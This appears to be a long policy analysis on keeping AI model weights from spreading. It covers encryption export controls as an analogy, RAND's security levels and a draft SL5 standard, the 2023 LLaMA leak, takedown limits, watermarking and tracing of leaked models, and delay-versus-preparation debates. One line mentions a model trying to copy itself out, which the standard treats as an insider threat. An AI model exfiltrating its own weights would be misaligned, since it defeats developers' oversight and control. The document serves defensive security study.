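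The same institute projected that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate was. Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the controls with helping to start the internet economy, but Bernstein, who had fought the controls in court for years, pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. The claim that the controls hurt American encryption companies is more plausible. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that American firms were teaming up with foreign encryption suppliers, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had all benefited. The controls had helped to create foreign alternatives to American encryption, which made the controls less effective.

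The rules were still causing harm fifteen years after they had gone. A browser and a website agree at the start of a connection on how to encrypt it, and software from the 1990s had to be able to use weak "export-grade" keys. Most engineers stopped using those keys after 2000, but the code that accepted them stayed in many devices and servers. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone who can interfere with the connection forces a vulnerable browser to use a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described earlier to be equally strong.) By then an attacker could crack such a key within hours and steal passwords. Logjam, disclosed that May, forced a similar downgrade through a flaw in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. FREAK affected Apple and Android devices connecting to hundreds of thousands of websites or more, so a rule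 meant for foreigners also endangered Americans.

The NSA seems to have found other ways to read what it wanted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe BULLRUN, a programme for breaking commercial encryption or secretly weakening it, and a British document from 2010 dates the start of the effort to about a decade earlier. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. This was a form of adaptation, though some of it made everyone's software less secure.

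### Whether weights resemble encryption

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that model weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Export controls work reasonably well on physical objects that officials can trace, but much less well on files. Gomes concludes that governments should put their controls in the hardware that runs the models.

The comparison with model weights holds for copying, since weights, like PGP, can't be recalled once they are online. A licensing rule also binds only developers within one country's reach. The American rule of January 2025 on exporting some model weights had the same limit before the government withdrew it that May.

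The comparison with encryption software is weaker when it comes to using the weights. Snuffle fitted on four sheets of paper, and PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer. Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages if printed at 3,000 characters a page, with two characters per byte. They also run only on costly chips, which authorities can still try to control. Nobody had that option with PGP, but controlling chips becomes less effective as running costs fall. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Hobbyists now run smaller quantised models at home.

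Far fewer organisations can make a frontier model than could write good encryption. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement to withhold encryption software would have needed nearly 70 countries, while one to withhold frontier weights might need only a handful of companies in two countries. It would have to include all of those companies, though, because one that publishes its weights can supply everyone else.

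Encryption also has a point beyond which improvement hardly matters. Once a foreign product used keys too long to find by exhaustive search, a government gained almost nothing by withholding a better American product. Models have not yet reached such a point for a government that wants to preserve a technological lead. Weights are much more like encryption when the goal is to keep a fixed level of skill in virology out of reach, because withholding a better model does little once another available model has that skill.

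The harms also differ in how much they depend on the number of users. The NSA feared that millions of ordinary conversations would become unreadable, and it could tolerate a small number of PGP users. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a small number of users may pose all of the danger. The encryption controls mostly succeeded in keeping strong encryption out of mass-market products while enthusiasts passed it around. A similar result for model weights would do little to reduce that danger, but it would help more against harms that grow with the number of users, such as routine fraud.

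Gomes's conclusion about hardware is partly right. AI chips resemble centrifuges in being physical and expensive, and Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones. Gomes proposes that new chips should keep tamper-proof records of large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. But the Clipper chip was also a hardware control, and it failed because a researcher found a way around it and because customers did not want a chip whose encryption the American government could unlock. Gomes acknowledges that even allies might similarly refuse to buy AI chips with a remote off-switch. Those allies would have fewer alternatives than Clipper's customers did, at least until their refusals helped a foreign chip industry grow, as the export controls had helped foreign encryption companies.

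Smuggling is another difficulty. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be over 5,000 chips, more than twice the number in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Chips already in use would also keep working for years without the new safeguards, so the control would come too late for any model they can run.

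## RAND's security levels for keeping weights from being stolen

The encryption controls applied to software that the public already had. A developer that keeps its weights private is in a better position because it can try to guard every copy. Its success depends mostly on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes and describes the security a developer would need against each.

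### The five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Besides hacking, the list includes bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it arrives and getting into the building.

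The classes of attacker differ in the people, time and money they have. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused these classes in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular software updates |
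| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Few copies, restricted interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
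| SL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND thinks the most capable countries can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. A developer's risk therefore depends on how much a government wants its model. The definition of SL5 also requires less certainty than that of SL4. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the operations in its row, while an SL5 system only has to be one that someone could plausibly claim does so.

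Many of the measures reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine can undo this work. At SL3, most staff also lose direct access to the weights. They use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

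Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the chips have to work on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although RAND did not consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024.

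Limits on outgoing data were much more controversial. At 100 kilobits per second, sending out Kimi K3's weights would take about four years, but the model's answers have to fit within the same limit. At four characters per token, that rate carries about 3,000 tokens a second, or roughly 270,000 thousand-token answers a day. That might be plenty for a research team but is far too little for a popular chatbot. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

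### A draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It did not believe that existing products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Since March 2025 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, has been working out what SL5 would require. Its first draft, version 0.1, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

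The draft has 43 controls adapted from a catalogue maintained by NIST, the US government's standards institute. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, so the full standard will be much longer. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft proposes running the most sensitive models on a network with no link to the internet or any other outside network. The weights would be held in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, which would run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave, and larger transfers would use encrypted drives. Staff would enter the secure areas in pairs, through double doors, without phones or other wireless devices. Racks holding the weights would need enough shielding to weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten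 billion in power.

A network like this can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to matter less by the time a developer needs SL5. They mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which they think would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it. If they are wrong, a developer would have to choose between SL5 and its customers. Thiergart (2025) listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question in *Security*, a talk she gave before the draft came out.

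Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. They haven't yet set the limit on outgoing data. A developer's own security chief would certify its buildings under the draft, and they question how much assurance that gives. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

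Today's chips also fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial suppliers do not design for attackers who can physically handle the hardware. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's plans include prototypes of new security measures and proposals for joint research with government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach that level.

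### How secure the leading developers are

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have some SL4 measures and that some developers were far behind. Her estimate was informal, based on working with the companies, and is now more than a year old. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, so a developer that allowed them on laptops had not finished SL2.

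Developers' safety policies typically tie stronger security to more capable models, but in 2024 RAND found that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Stelling and colleagues later scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for "risk treatment", which covers information security along with other safeguards, was 21%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every risk treatment criterion would have scored 54% in that category.

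Those scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues found that many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording in a policy probably makes a violation harder to prove.

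There is some interest in going further. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for their contributions. The draft states that these acknowledgments do not imply endorsement, and it commits neither company to SL5.

### What higher levels cost

A major drawback of SL5 is that it slows research. The draft bans writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher who wants to examine a model's weights has to write a program, have it tested and signed, and wait for the result before trying the next idea. Training one model across several sites may become impractical, because the draft also bans direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical drives.

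Hiring also gets harder. Thiergart argued in her talk that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that a very large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that the strict separation of information usual in government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard therefore relies on private background checks and having two people present. It also allows remote offices if they have the same physical security as the data centres.

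A developer at a higher security level can work with fewer partners. RAND recommends that a developer vet its investors at SL4. To reach SL5, it would have to make its own software and hardware or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Some customers want to run a model in their own data centres, which RAND says also need protection. A developer at a high security level would have to turn these customers away or persuade them to build the same defences.

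Buildings and chips take the longest. A chip's designers have to include the security features before manufacturing begins, so developers must request them years ahead and commit money before they know whether their models will be dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5. The Task Force's figure of six months applies only to a developer that has already made this investment. A company in a close race may be reluctant to invest early if its competitors don't.

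### How theft prevention fails

A developer has to stop every serious attempt. If ten independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. RAND estimates how feasible each technique is for a single operation, and warns that the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

A developer may never find out that its weights were stolen. RAND cites evidence that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the major state attacks they know of. This makes it difficult to decide when to move from prevention to containment, because the natural trigger would be the theft itself. British officials facing a similar decision in 2009 could count patients, but a developer that knows of no thefts may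 have either good security or poor detection.

Security can also come too late. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model in 2027 and opens its SL5 facility in 2029. Weaker defences protect the weights for those two years, and moving them to the new facility will not recover a copy stolen in 2028. A government trying to keep a technological lead may tolerate this, because the facility will protect later models. But the facility comes too late for anyone trying to keep a certain level of virology skill out of reach if the stolen model already has that skill.

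Even perfect protection of the weights file would not prevent distillation or publication, and it would not protect what the developer's staff know about how they made the model.

### Know-how is harder to protect than a file

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. By one estimate they cite, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

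Twenty experts helped identify 44 attack vectors, most of which also apply to weights. Six are specific to know-how and mainly involve watching or talking to people, for example by drawing an employee into conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated human sources as the greatest threat. They also thought that even the weakest class of attacker could use some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

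Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of weights far more than the theft of ideas. A connection that would take four years to send Kimi K3's weights would send a thousand-word description of a training method in about half a second. The most valuable ideas don't necessarily take long to describe. Participants in the experts' workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

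Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, letting each person know only what their work requires. They propose five security levels for know-how, which build on the levels for weights. The first two are largely ordinary good practice. The third adds formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. The fourth requires staff to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take holidays, partly so that irregularities come to light while they are away. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, restricts all the work to approved sites, and may require the developer to house staff there.

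Such rules could seriously damage AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas. The developer's own AI tools also make it harder to keep teams separate, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. The experts from the intelligence world mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate know-how completely.

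How much the theft of a training method matters depends on the thief. A small terrorist group without a large cluster could use stolen weights, but could do little with a training method except sell it. A rival state has clusters, and a good method could improve every model it trains afterwards. Guarding the weights while know-how leaks may therefore keep a dangerous model from small groups for some time, but it does much less to preserve a lead over another state.

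### Which attackers prevention can stop

If Thiergart's estimate was right, most leading developers could already stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals by 2025. It is less clear whether they could stop criminal groups and insiders. A developer that has fully implemented SL3 can probably stop most of them, but outsiders can't easily tell which developers have done so. Insiders are probably harder to stop than criminal groups, because they start with access that an outside group might spend months trying to get.

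A developer with all of SL4 in place could probably stop a routine operation by a foreign intelligence service, but Thiergart credited only the most advanced developers with even parts of SL4. If one of the most capable states made stealing a particular model a top priority, probably no developer could stop it today. RAND's experts disagreed widely on this. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation. The SL5 draft is an attempt to show that a system could, but it won't do so before 2028.

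SL3 can help keep a dangerous model from the general public. Criminals and disgruntled employees are the thieves most likely to sell a model or post it online, and they are the ones a developer has a realistic chance of stopping. But SL3 offers little protection against theft by a rival state, which is the main concern for a government trying to stay ahead of one.

These judgements may not hold for long. RAND defined its classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and capable AI models can replace some of the people and save much of the time. Thiergart mentioned in her talk that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with modest resources increasingly dangerous. A criminal group may soon run operations that RAND's experts thought only a state could manage, and the SL3 measures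 they recommended in 2024 might not stop it.

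## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the limits of takedown

Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights without anyone breaking in. It announced the model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of roughly 7 to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights only to people who applied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta considered applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society case by case. On 3 March, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of all four sizes, about 235 GB. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so once they hold every piece between them, others can download it without the original uploader.

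A machine-learning researcher who posts as shawwn told The Verge what happened next. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files he already had and found a working link to Meta's own servers. The leaker had apparently included the link Meta sent when it approved their application. It delivered 220 MB a second, enough to fetch the whole set in about 18 minutes, and shawwn told everyone about it. Meta closed the link within two hours. Shawwn then spent 90 minutes copying everything to Cloudflare's R2, a storage service that does not charge for downloads, and pointed his download script there. His announcement soon had more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

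He also thought Meta could identify the leaker, because it had probably generated a separate link for each applicant. He was guessing about Meta's system, but giving each recipient a unique link or copy is an easy way to deter leaks, as long as recipients know about it beforehand.

Meta did not deny the leak and told Vice that it stood by sharing models with researchers. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and the site complied. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero invited Meta and one of the uploaders to discuss the request in public. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove shawwn's repository. It alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) infringed its rights equally, so GitHub disabled the entire network of 403 repositories. But shawwn's repository held only the download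 script, while the weights were in the torrent, on Cloudflare's servers and on the disks of everyone who had finished downloading them.

By then people were getting better results from the model. The consensus on Twitter had at first been that LLaMA was poor, but shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made the output too random and let the model repeat itself. After changing a few of them, he found the largest version close to OpenAI's GPT-3. In mid-March researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a cheap method for fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. In April the company Together AI began rebuilding LLaMA's training data as a public dataset called RedPajama. Neither project needed the leak, since Stanford could have applied for the weights and Together AI could work from Meta's paper. But the leak let anyone try Alpaca's method without asking Meta for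 the weights.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared. Anyone who accepted the licence could get the weights and use them for many commercial purposes. The leak may have made it easier for Meta to choose open release, because restricting access had just failed, but Meta might well have done so anyway. After July there was little reason to look for the leaked files. If Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same day without the leak, even a perfect takedown in March would have kept a model of LLaMA's quality from the public for only four and a half months.

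### Later leaks

Another set of weights leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed a few days later that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. He did not demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. Miqu and LLaMA both seem to have leaked through people their developers had trusted with a copy.

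In 2026 Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak included no model weights, but it shows how a takedown works when the owner reacts quickly. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a release on 31 March contained a file pointing to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 source files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. According to Fortune (2026), an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

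GitHub received Anthropic's takedown notice late on the day of the Claude Code leak, whereas Meta had taken 17 days to send one. Anthropic's notice still came too late, because other users had copied the code within hours. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes the start of Claw-Code, a rewrite of the leaked program. Like distillation, a rewrite reproduces what the original does without copying the file, so a search for copies will not find it.

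### What Facebook caught and missed in 2019

The best figures on an attempt to contain a digital file come from a video of the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. The gunman broadcast the killings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a statement by Rosen, a Facebook vice president, reports that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about it, a user of the message board 8chan had linked to a copy on a file-sharing site. Rosen believed the wider spread began there, because many later copies were screen recordings showing the same bookmarks toolbar.

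Facebook made a short fingerprint of the original video, called a hash, that let its software recognise visually similar videos. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that users had posted, a total of about 17 copies a second. One in five of the copies Facebook found had passed the upload filter. The true share was presumably higher, because Facebook could not count copies it never found.

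Rosen attributed the misses to the number of versions of the video. Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. Some people edited the video to defeat the filter, but others filmed a television with their phones, recorded their computer screens or cut the footage into clips. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), another Facebook statement, reports that the company added audio matching to find screen recordings and shared the versions with other technology companies through a joint database.

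The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that Facebook eventually removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, but found that copies remained on the site a year later. Daalder's *Mosque attack video still online* (2020) reported that researchers also found the footage on at least 14 websites that March. The removals therefore made Facebook users much less likely to come across the video by accident, but anyone who wanted it could still find it.

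A hosting site that blocked 80% of attempts to upload a leaked model would still not contain it if a single public post were enough to make the weights available to everyone. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have an 89% chance of getting at least one copy through. The site could remove that copy later, but people might have downloaded it by then.

Weights are easier to filter than video in some ways. Few people can upload a terabyte, or would want to, and nobody can copy a model by filming a screen. But even if nobody is trying to evade the filter, ordinary users will still produce altered copies that an exact match will miss, because they quantise models to make them cheaper to run and fine-tune them to do particular jobs better.

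### Recognising a leaked model

The simplest filter for weights is a cryptographic hash, the output of a one-way function like those that Bernstein used in Snuffle. In practice, two different files never produce the same hash. After a leak, the developer could send the hashes of its files to every large hosting site without revealing anything about the weights, and the sites could check each upload with very little computation. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, as does splitting the file, compressing it or saving it in another format. Facebook's video hash tolerated some changes because it described what the video looked like rather than the exact contents of the file.

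To catch altered copies, a site needs a fingerprint that survives the changes. The developer can add one before anyone else gets the model, for example by training it to give a strange reply to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Casper and colleagues call these model watermarks. They cite tests in which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and pruning (deleting less important weights) made some current watermarks undetectable. Other watermarks are considerably harder to remove, but distillation or several kinds of tampering used together can still defeat them.

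Researchers can also trace a model's descent without a watermark. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so they still closely resemble the parent's. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models came from independent training runs, and a method that reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone.

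Testing one pair of models takes little computing, but charting all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands more models every day. Casper and colleagues therefore consider tracing across the whole site impractical with current methods. A takedown is easier because the site has to compare each upload with only one leaked model, so a thousand uploads would need a thousand comparisons.

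False alarms could be a bigger problem than the computing needed to test uploads. To take invented numbers, suppose a site receives 5,000 uploads a day, one of them descends from the leaked model, and the test wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. Staff would then get about five false alarms for every real copy. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more heavily altered copies.

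People can hide a model's origin in several ways. They can merge it with other models, which can confound existing tests because these are mostly designed for models with a single parent. Distillation produces a model with new weights, possibly in a different architecture, although Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that compares models from the outside and might work in this case. An encrypted archive hides the weights from any test. Most tests also need the original weights for comparison, so a developer that wants to act while a leak is still private would have to give its weights to the hosting site or run the tests itself.

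The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing and watermarking to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid it. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to build these techniques in. Developers do not seem to be pressing for this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing or watermarking as a safety measure in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models or model families, though they point out that a developer may use a method without mentioning it.

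### Removing copies and refusing to run them

Once a site has recognised a leaked model, it needs a reason to remove it. Meta and Anthropic both used copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the copyright owner sends a notice and the site disables the material. If the user who posted it objects, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the material unless the owner has begun legal action, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

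Copyright may be a weak basis for removing weights. GitHub warns owners that facts, including data, are generally not protected, and an uploader could argue that weights are just the output of a mechanical calculation on other people's text. Hugging Face and GitHub complied with Meta's requests anyway, and most hosts probably would, since complying costs them less than a lawsuit. But the process depends on the owner objecting, so a government that wants to take down a dangerous model its developer published under a permissive licence needs some other law.

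Storage companies can also refuse to host the files. Most charge for each gigabyte downloaded. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, a thousand downloads of the LLaMA set would have cost shawwn almost $12,000. Cloudflare's R2 service charged him nothing for downloads, which made Cloudflare an important chokepoint for a few days. If it had closed his account, he would have had to find another service with free downloads or send people back to the slow torrent.

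Companies that rent out GPUs could refuse to run the model. They could search customers' files for known hashes, or send a running model the secret prompt that reveals its watermark. Customers could evade both checks by encrypting the files and using confidential computing, unless the provider insisted on inspecting what it ran. A refusal would hardly have mattered for LLaMA. Shawwn reported that the largest version ran on a single A100, which cost about $2 an hour to rent, and smaller versions needed less memory. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs far more memory, so its users have fewer places to run it.

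Legal action can also target people who hold a copy. A takedown notice removes a public post, whereas a law against possession gives people a reason to delete the file from their own disks. New Zealand has such a law for extreme material. In *Acting Chief Censor bans video featuring the March 15 Mosque attacks*, the Classification Office warned that downloading, sharing or even viewing the video was an offence. Known holders may comply quickly. If a report by the website Techyon is right, a software project called Heretic removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled after a single legal notice sent on Meta's behalf.

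### Three aims of a takedown

Takedown fails to erase every copy of a file once the file is public. It did not erase LLaMA, Claude Code's source or the Christchurch video, even though the effort against the video involved some of the largest technology companies and the police, and almost everyone was revolted by it. A developer might have more success containing a private leak with a few known holders, but it still could not verify that they had deleted every copy.

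Takedown often works when the aim is to reduce casual access. Removing a model from Hugging Face forces people who would have clicked a button to find a torrent, trust its anonymous creator and perhaps wait most of a day. Many will not bother. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, though this is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Like the encryption controls, takedown helps more against routine fraud than against a determined group, which will wait for the torrent.

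A takedown can sometimes slow the spread of leaked weights. Closing Meta's direct link caused little delay, because shawwn had a replacement ready 90 minutes after he started work on it and the torrent was still running. The best opportunity was probably earlier, when hardly anyone had finished downloading. If shawwn's estimate of 16 hours for the download was typical, the torrent may have depended on the original uploader for much of the first day, and disconnecting them might have stopped it. Larger files extend this period. On a 100-megabit connection, the LLaMA set takes about five hours to download and Kimi K3 about 35. But a developer could use this period only if it noticed the leak at once and already knew whom to call at the uploader's internet provider.

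The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer can also make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Llama 2 had something like this effect on the leaked LLaMA weights, although Meta presumably did not release it for that reason. This option is useful when the leaked model has an embarrassing flaw, but not when its capabilities make it dangerous, since people who want those capabilities will keep the old version.

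### The costs of takedown

Anthropic's notice to GitHub led to the removal of thousands of repositories by mistake. Ars Technica reports that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub disabled a network of 8,100 repositories, including many legitimate forks of code that Anthropic itself had made public. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic later reduced the takedown to one repository and 96 forks. About 99% of the disabled repositories were therefore outside the final request.

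GitHub used to disable every fork automatically along with the original. In *A Better DMCA Process*, it announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork, because forks often differ from their parent. But naming each fork is slow when copies multiply by the hour. GitHub now acts against a whole network if it has more than 100 repositories and the owner alleges that all or most of them infringe. This rule allowed Meta to remove 403 repositories with one letter, but it also led to Anthropic's mistaken takedown. GitHub could restore those repositories within days because it had only disabled them. A rule requiring hosts to delete suspected copies permanently would make similar mistakes harder to undo.

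Takedowns also attract attention. Rosen thought that news reports about the Christchurch video had probably led people to look for it and share it with friends. In LLaMA's case, shawwn built his mirror because Meta had closed the link, and his announcement then went viral. GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, so Meta's notice publicly confirmed that the files were genuine and identified the repository that had been distributing them.

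A public takedown notice could do more harm than good when a file is obscure, because it draws attention to the file. The added publicity hardly matters if the file is already famous. A developer that finds its weights on a forum with a dozen readers might do better to contact the forum's owner quietly, and save public notices for when the file appears on a large site.

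## Claude Mythos Preview and the use of a delay

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, which is one reason to keep the most dangerous models from the public permanently. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something close to this for models that could help "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small hostile states. Toner replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that such a policy would become more intrusive and less effective over time, and that the time it gained should be used to prepare for the model's spread. Anthropic tested both positions in practice in 2026 when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

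### Denial or preparation

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose measures modelled on the controls on nuclear and chemical weapons. The first is to track every advanced AI chip. Sellers would need licences and would have to report resales, and chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. Developers would also guard their weights and research ideas more closely. For publicly available models, they would filter dangerous requests and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need riskier capabilities.

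They want security good enough against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, roughly the aim of RAND's SL3. They don't try to stop the most capable states from stealing weights, because they think this is implausible and that trying would likely drive foreign researchers away. They also think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely to use such a weapon. They suggest an international agreement against publishing models as skilled as an expert virologist.

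Toner accepts that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. She bases her objection on the falling cost of matching any given level of performance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

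A government that wants to deny everyone a fixed capability therefore has to watch smaller and smaller computers. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors there would at first only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

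Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Power companies could rework their security, and governments could plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many strains. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

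The buffer gets longer if a capability spreads later, so Toner supports keeping frontier models private for some months. It also gets longer if defenders learn about the capability sooner. Developers have begun testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, and a worrying result can prompt preparations before the capability fully arrives.

Both sides want some delay and some preparation, though the titles of their work suggest a wider disagreement. Toner criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for wanting to prevent spread indefinitely, but the expert version of their paper calls non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. The two sides disagree about whether delay or preparation deserves more effort, and the answer depends on how long spread can be delayed and how long preparation takes. A system for tracking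 every chip might take years to build, and if the dangerous capability will run on a gaming computer by then, the effort would have been better spent on preparation. A delay of a few months would also be of little use if preparation takes a decade.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

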